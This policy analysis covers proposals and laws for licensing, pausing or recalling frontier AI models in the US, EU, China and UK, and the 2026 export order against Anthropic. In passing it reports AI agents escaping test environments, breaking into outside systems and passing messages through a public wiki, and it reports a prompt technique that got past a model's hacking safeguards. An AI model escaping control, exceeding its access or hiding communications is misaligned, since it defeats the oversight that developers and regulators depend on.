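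*Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post from the day of publication, reported that the draft had no sponsors in Congress. A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a milder successor. Under its terms, independent auditors would check a frontier system, and a federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit. It exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, so a company could perhaps have trained a leading system and stayed exempt. The Center closed in 2025. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an account of the closure, blames hiring mistakes and funders who prefer research to advocacy.

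### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for frontier models in 2023, as CSIS notes, but its 2026 position is weaker. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as Trump's order, calls for a mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tests models by agreement with developers, would carry out the evaluation. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". Developers would have to publish its findings and their own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, for instance because it lacked staff or hardware, developers could release the model without penalty.

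The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that this gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Congress could weaken the rule without amending it by underfunding the agency. The institute contrasted the plan with one Anthropic proposed the same month, which was modelled on aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse a deployment.

Lehane went further in September, calling for governments to set shared safety standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". He did not propose requiring official approval for training runs.

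| Step | S. 5616 | Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | OpenAI's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of a planned run | None | Yes, from 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
| Permission to train | None | Yes, for high-concern systems | None |
| Tests before release | The developer runs a test that the government designs | The agency can make outside tests a condition of a permit | CAISI tests the most capable models |
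| Permission to release | None, but an official can prohibit release | Yes, for high-concern systems | None |
| Revocation | The Attorney General can ask a court for an order | The President can suspend permits in an emergency | None |

### Harm that nobody can undo

Supporters of licensing argue that some AI harms may be irreversible. Mark and Scher observe that governments usually regulate after a disaster. Congress, for example, passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of Wall Street, only after unemployment in the Great Recession had peaked. A system more capable than people might leave no chance to respond afterward, so someone has to check it before it can do harm.

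Waiting for approval can also do harm by delaying models that could help defenders find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that defenders need such models quickly enough to stay ahead. A licence can partly meet this objection by allowing release to selected users first, as the Center for AI Policy's deployment permit would have done.

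Many harms will also appear only in use. Daniel Ho of Stanford has cautioned that testing before deployment "is not enough" without reports of what goes wrong afterwards, according to Biometric Update. This is a reason to keep the licence and add monitoring. The irreversibility argument is strongest for licensing the publication of weights, and weaker for licensing a model that a developer hosts and can switch off. For training, it depends on whether a model can do lasting damage before release, through theft or by escaping control. People who doubt this will see little reason to require permission to train.

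### Whether officials can judge safety

In the summer of 2026, the US government began to informally influence the release of AI models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". The Institute for Security and Technology likewise notes that methods for some of the evaluations OpenAI wants do not exist yet.

Supporters can answer that the tests are better in some fields than in others. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that Trump's order rejects an "FDA for AI" but still sets up a government benchmark for dangerous cyber capabilities, which a mandatory regime could use. CAISI would also bring experience, having completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, as Fortune reported. But this answer works only for dangers that someone has learned to measure. For loss of control, legislators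 would have to choose between two mistakes, a regulator that demands proof and so refuses nearly everything, or one that accepts a plausible story and refuses almost nothing.

thezvi thinks the Center for AI Policy's bill chose the wrong one. It gave a refused company an appeal and then access to the courts, like a criminal defendant, although the bill's main purpose was to prevent wrongful approvals. Random panels make the problem worse if companies can reapply. Suppose that each panel had an independent one-in-ten chance of approving an unsafe model. Three applications would then give the company a 27% chance of getting it through.

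Speed is a separate difficulty. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, even if Congress gives an agency clear authority. Under S. 5616, a review, a second review and an appeal could take 90 days each, or about nine months. If a developer does one or two frontier runs a year, its model could be out of date by the time it wins the appeal. Deadlines help, but a legislature must still decide what happens when the agency misses one. OpenAI's plan would then allow the model's release, while a true licence would continue to block it, giving companies a strong reason to support the agency's budget.

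### Whether companies would obey a refusal

Large American developers would probably comply with a licensing requirement. In 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. LawAI, a legal research institute, described the government's action against Anthropic that June as a "de facto licensing regime". These cases concerned release, though, and OpenAI's delay was short. A refusal to allow training would harm a company far more and give it more reason to look for a way around the requirement.

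The most obvious way to avoid a licensing requirement is to train in another country. Lehane warns that badly designed rules could drive innovation overseas. Belfield replies that frontier training needs advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore make access to large numbers of chips conditional on following the rules.

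This reply works against a company that plans to move and buy new chips. It works less well for chips already abroad, and it needs the cooperation of the few countries where the suppliers are. Developers might also spread a training run across many smaller sites. A reader of the Center for AI Policy's bill raised this possibility with thezvi, who expected such training to remain too inefficient for dangerous models for some time but agreed that governments could eventually lose the ability to monitor compute. S. 5616 would have required foreign developers to submit models they wanted to offer to American users, but it could not have stopped them from training those models or selling them elsewhere.

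### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can distort a regulator's decisions even when its tests are good and companies obey it. It happens when an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees, either by going easy on them or by keeping their competitors out.

Licensing is more prone to this than disclosure is, because an applicant's rivals gain so much from a refusal. The Center for AI Policy's criteria included the applicant's resources and reputation, which newcomers lack. thezvi feared that officials could use their discretion to keep out new developers, or to refuse a permit to someone they disliked, such as Elon Musk.

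OpenAI's recent lobbying has revived the suspicion that licensing would mainly benefit the largest companies. In August 2026 it asked California to add rules to SB 53, which Fortune (2026) noted was a break with the usual assumption that companies want less regulation. In September it sent proposals to Congress, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observed that a well-resourced frontier lab already does everything on the list, so such rules would put little burden on the leading companies. But OpenAI has moved away from licensing since 2023. If licensing mainly benefited the largest companies, we would expect them to keep asking for it, though OpenAI may have judged that Washington would not agree.

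The usual way to protect small developers from the burden of licensing is to exempt them. Few could afford a frontier run anyway, so requiring a licence would add little to the barrier they already face. But with so few applicants, the agency would deal with the same companies every year and depend on them for information and staff, which could lead it to favour them. The Center for AI Policy's bill tried to limit this risk. Senior officials at the agency could not own AI shares or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would also have excluded many of the people best able to assess a safety case.

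Fixed technical criteria would leave less room for favouritism, but thezvi doubts they would be enough, because a determined company could technically meet almost any list of criteria while building something dangerous. Officials need some discretion to catch this, but that discretion also lets them favour their friends, a problem none of the American designs has solved.

### Company A's permits

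S. 5616 would not have required Company A to get permission for its training run, and the company's six months of internal use would not have counted as deployment. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a run of 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at or near the frontier would have needed hardware and training permits before it began, and another permit to keep the weights. If the panel had refused the training permit and Company A had gone ahead, the people responsible would have faced at least ten years in prison. OpenAI's plan would not restrict the run or the internal use, and would require a government evaluation only before public release.

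## What frontier AI laws now let a regulator stop

None of the American licensing designs became law. The frontier AI laws that did pass give officials some power over models on the market and almost none over training. Of the rules in force, China's come closest to a licence, because companies there must go through a government review before they offer a chatbot to the public. But they can train a model without that review.

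| Law | Can an official forbid a training run? | Can an official block or recall a release? | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, within the EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
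| China's generative AI measures | No | Yes | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | No frontier AI statute | None |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Yes, in an emergency | Yes, in an emergency | $10 million per violation per day, and ten years in prison |

### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers book their computing power well before a run starts, so this notice can arrive during training. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market. Even if the Commission rejects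 that argument, the developer may keep training.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 5 bans certain systems outright, such as ones that manipulate people into harming themselves, but the ban covers selling them, putting them into service or using them, not training them.

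The Commission has much stronger powers over a model that is already on the market. It can demand documents (Article 91), test the model (Article 92), order measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For the tests, it can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

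*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission stop a release. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A company facing a recall would surely argue that such a drastic measure needs at least as much evidence as an order to add safeguards. It might well win, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

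The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office would usually hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A well-funded laboratory with turnover below €500 million would therefore risk at most €15 million, a small part of the cost of a frontier training run. A developer outside Europe can also comply with a withdrawal order by leaving the EU market, and continue training. Leaving would be expensive for a company with large European sales, so the threat of an order may still influence what it decides to build.

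The Commission might be able to affect training indirectly. Article 93 does not limit risk reduction to steps taken after release, so the Commission might ask the provider of a released model to change how it trains the next version. But the provider would have a good defence in Article 2.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received one, most of them not already in informal contact with the office. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 11 September Commission spokesman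 Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had caused several incidents that year. In one, an agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office thought the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both of them formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not yet restricted a model or fined anyone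 in either case.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) report that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes "testing", and an agent that escapes from a test was part of that testing until it escaped. The exclusion has an exception for real-world testing, but this does not clearly bring the escape under the Act, which defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not intend the agent to leave. The Commission's case is easier if the model was already on the market in some form, because its provider then had continuing duties to assess risks and report serious incidents.

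The AI Office also depends heavily on companies to tell it about incidents. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but when OpenAI reported that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has since opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, which should make it harder for a developer to hide an incident.

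The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, changed other parts of the Act in 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The postponements did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

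### California and New York rely on disclosure

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

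No official approves the framework, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a company to stop training or withdraw a model. The law does require a company to follow its framework, not just publish it. If a company promised to halt any training run in which the model learned to copy itself to other computers, and then carried on when this happened, the Attorney General could sue. But the company decides what to promise, and it can later drop a promise by changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

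New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same model, but gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports and can make rules, but it cannot refuse to allow a model's release. Illinois went a little further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires developers to hire outside evaluators, according to CSIS. California and New York only require them to disclose whether they did.

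### What legislators removed from earlier bills

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from training a covered model until they had written a safety protocol, protected the model against theft and built in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy under the developer's control. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

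Under the bill, a company with the required documents and controls could still have begun training without a licence or any other official approval. But a court could have stopped a release, and perhaps a training run that lacked the required protections, before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models even when they did low-risk work and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

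The legislature weakened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom. Earlier drafts would have created a state agency for frontier models and required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied. Legislators removed both provisions in August 2024 after industry objected.

CSIS found that the shutdown requirement was among SB 1047's most controversial provisions and went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the EU's AI Act. None of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it. SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers.

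The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade a large developer to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text omits that ban. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators accepted amendments that replaced most of the bill with language modelled on SB 53. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. A requirement for outside evaluation had also been removed, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California legislators added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it.

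CSIS concludes that heavy regulation failed while rules that matched industry practice became law. That is true of these bills, but it also means that the laws in force mostly require what the leading companies were already doing voluntarily. Such rules can expose a careless company but are unlikely to change the plans of a careful one that is building something dangerous.

### China reviews services before release

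China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these requirements cover any general-purpose chatbot.

China's official "filing" process works much like a licence, because companies normally wait for acceptance before a public launch. A company tests its model and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials then question the model themselves and pass the application to Beijing. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

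The review mainly covers what a model writes. A February 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and intellectual property violations. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 test questions at random, and the model must answer 90% of them acceptably. A model could do well on this test and still be very good at breaking into computers. China has therefore shown that a government can make every major developer wait for permission, but it has not shown that officials can judge catastrophic risk, which is the harder problem for the American designs.

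The rules also affect training, but only through the data. Developers must use lawful sources, and under the 2024 standard they should check at least 4,000 items by hand and find 96% acceptable. A company that ignored these requirements could still finish training and would face the consequences when it applied to release the model. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory needs no permission under them to train a frontier model or use one internally. It is less clear whether the laboratory may publish the weights without a filing, because the measures regulate services.

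Officials can order a company to correct a breach and can suspend its service if it refuses. They can also have foreign services blocked inside China. Fines come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data.

### The United Kingdom relies on agreement

Britain has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests leading models before release, but only with the developers' consent. A company could refuse access, or release a model against the institute's advice, without breaking any law. The government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but by the start of 2026 it had not published a bill.

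Some general laws could restrict an AI company for other reasons. Ministers can block the purchase of an AI business under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the media regulator Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to a service that fails to deal with illegal content. Neither law lets an official forbid a training run because of what the model might be able to do.

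### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors have not introduced it as a bill.

The draft would apply the states' approach nationally and add outside audits. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire a private, government-licensed auditor. The auditor would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the company had followed it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask courts for injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The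 summary mentions no power to suspend a training run or recall a model. An injunction could force a company to hire an auditor or publish a missing report, but a company that had met the requirements could release its model even if officials thought it was dangerous.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would license the auditors. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, compared with a current budget of $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

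### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

In July the same sponsors took the frontier AI provisions out of the draft, revised them and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. The bill, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let an official stop a training run.

Its ordinary duties depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also need a safety framework, an annual audit and, normally every three months, a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to report on their safety at least every six months. Most breaches would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

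One clause requires registration, though its wording resembles a licensing rule. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details. It does not have to mention the model, and the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to reject a complete statement. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

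The verification organisations could not stop anything either. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk and recommend corrections. The developer would then have to say what it plans to do, and the organisation would give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill itself sets no penalty for a developer that answers honestly but does too little, although regulations written later might make some corrections compulsory. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

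The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending.

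The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement, and could skip advance notice if the danger was too urgent. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that point.

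During the provisional stage, courts could hear only constitutional claims. After that, a company could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who wilfully broke an order would face up to ten years in prison.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and any new model trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model. It would not bind an unconnected rival who distilled it.

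This is the broadest power to halt training in any of these laws and bills, but the Secretary would have to show that a particular model posed an imminent danger. The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing and must have "adequate evidence", which would seldom exist before a training run starts. The power therefore suits a model that has already begun to do something alarming, in training or in internal use.

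The bill's definitions also leave unclear whether it covers unfinished models. It defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount of compute and that someone makes available or uses in commerce. A company halfway through its first large training run could argue that it does not have one yet. The government could reply that the bill expressly covers the "development" of frontier models and defines a frontier developer to include a company that has "initiated the training" of one. The government's reading is probably the better one, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words about models in training.

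The section would also limit the government by becoming the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Supporters of strong regulation may regret this if a future Secretary is unwilling to act. Companies would gain some protection against sudden orders under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

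The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still there in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee vote that month and hoped to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Containment rules would matter for training because they would apply before anything had gone wrong. A separate House bill, published the week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

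### Company A under these laws

No official could use the laws in this section to stop Company A's run or its six months of internal use. If the company planned to sell the model in the EU, it would probably have to notify the European Commission during training. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, it would have to send California quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the run or the internal use, but only with evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, for example if the model had begun to attack hospital computers.

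## Export controls and other powers the US government already holds

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for more than two weeks. These controls exist to keep sensitive goods and knowledge away from foreign adversaries, and the government needed no frontier AI law to use them this way. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, reviews eleven groups of existing powers like this one. It concludes that they could not support a full system for licensing AI hardware, training and release, because Congress would have to authorize a scheme that large.

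Individual powers can still do a lot. The memo ranks three statutes among the most promising, but all three give the government little power over a training run inside the United States.

| Statute | Training inside the United States | Release to Americans | Transfer abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | The government can demand reports and, in theory, decide who gets chips | The government can demand test results | Not its purpose |
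| Export Control Reform Act | Only by keeping foreign staff away from the model | No, though the Anthropic order had that effect | Yes for weights and chips; disputed for answers to prompts |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only if a foreign person has an interest in the dealings | Only on the same condition | Yes, except for "informational materials" |

### The Defense Production Act

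Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the President could direct private industry towards military needs. It has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times. Section 705 lets the government collect information from companies, and Biden's executive order apparently relied on it for its reporting duties. Critics objected that the Act is about production rather than restriction. The Institute for Law & AI's memo finds that objection weak but calls Biden's use of section 705 unusual, because earlier administrations had mostly used it for one-off industry surveys, while Biden wanted companies to report indefinitely.

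Title I of the Act might let officials stop a training run before it begins. It allows the President to make companies put certain contracts first, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The memo describes two possible ways of using this against AI developers. The Commerce Department could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or order a company that failed them to put other work ahead of a dangerous model.

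Neither is likely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid pandemic the government used only the milder power over contracts, to speed up the production of masks and ventilators. A court would probably also demand clearer authority under the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize agency action on questions of great economic importance. The Act's 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025, so any later use depends on Congress renewing it again.

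Section 708 is more practical, though it binds only companies that choose to take part. It protects them from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. Without this protection, competitors who agree to hold back a product risk such a suit. The memo lists agreements to pause training, or to limit how fast training runs grow, among those that section 708 could cover.

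### Export control law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau lists more than 3,000 items that need a licence for export to some or all destinations. Advanced chips are on the list and need a licence for export to China. A rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 would have added model weights to the list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

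The bureau can also require a licence for an item not on the list by sending one company an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce usually writes privately to an American chip or equipment maker about particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public restriction.

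An American company that trains a model in America with American staff exports nothing. The export regulations also generally don't cover software that its owner has published without limits on further distribution. Export law therefore restricts a model that stays on its developer's servers more than one whose weights anyone can download. This is backwards for safety, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

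One export control applies to people rather than items. Americans need a licence to "support" foreign missile, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons work, certain countries' military intelligence, or some chip production in China. The regulations define support broadly enough to include ordinary employment. Commerce could stop Americans from helping with frontier training runs in certain countries by adding that work to the list, but the rule would still not cover runs in the United States.

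### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the usual basis for sanctions. Once the President declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block or regulate foreign transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Anthropic order, points out that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. An order under this Act could therefore avoid the dispute over whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

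The Berman Amendment, a clause in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, forbids the President to restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. The Act also has no equivalent of the Commerce Department's is-informed letters, which impose export license requirements on individual companies. It would apply to domestic training only if the government found some foreign interest in it, perhaps through an investor or a supplier.

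### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, was for the general public, while Mythos, which had fewer, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

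At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

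Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets the government require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by switching the models off for everyone. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data, which might let the company block only foreigners under a similar order in future.

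The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the export order as a last resort. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon technique's results. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but if they are right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable was withdrawn.

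Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation. In February and March, after a quarrel over military use of Anthropic's models, the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge later called the evidence for those measures "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, insisted that the June order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026).

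On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House also questioned the procedure. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology, and whether other developers' models had the same abilities. Kessler told the July hearing that is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be a good answer for the military intelligence provision, which provides for such letters, but it is weaker for the emerging technology provision, because the statute sets out a separate process for it.

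On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 Act and the emergency powers act. Its complaint also used the informational materials argument. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

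Three days later Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models. The withdrawal removed the restriction Legion was complaining about, which left a court little reason to decide whether the order had been lawful.

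### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Whether the order is legal depends mainly on what Anthropic's foreign users received. Under the regulations, sending a controlled item out of the country is an export, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export." "Release" here means revealing the technology to someone, not launching a product.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a chatbot's user receives no technology in this sense, because the user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not one either. The bureau has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends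 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website.

Critics of the order also point to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under export law. They argue that the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The bill suggests that Commerce lacks the power but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes write a law to settle doubts about existing law.

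The essay anticipates the government's reply that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to release. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. In response, the essay compares models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code, the form that a computer runs, to the source code that a programmer wrote, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. If laborious extraction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers a release.

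The comparison is legally sound but may understate the danger, since distillation can work with very few examples. Even so, the government's argument best supports a limit on bulk querying, and offers little support for barring a Canadian lawyer from asking Fable a question about a contract.

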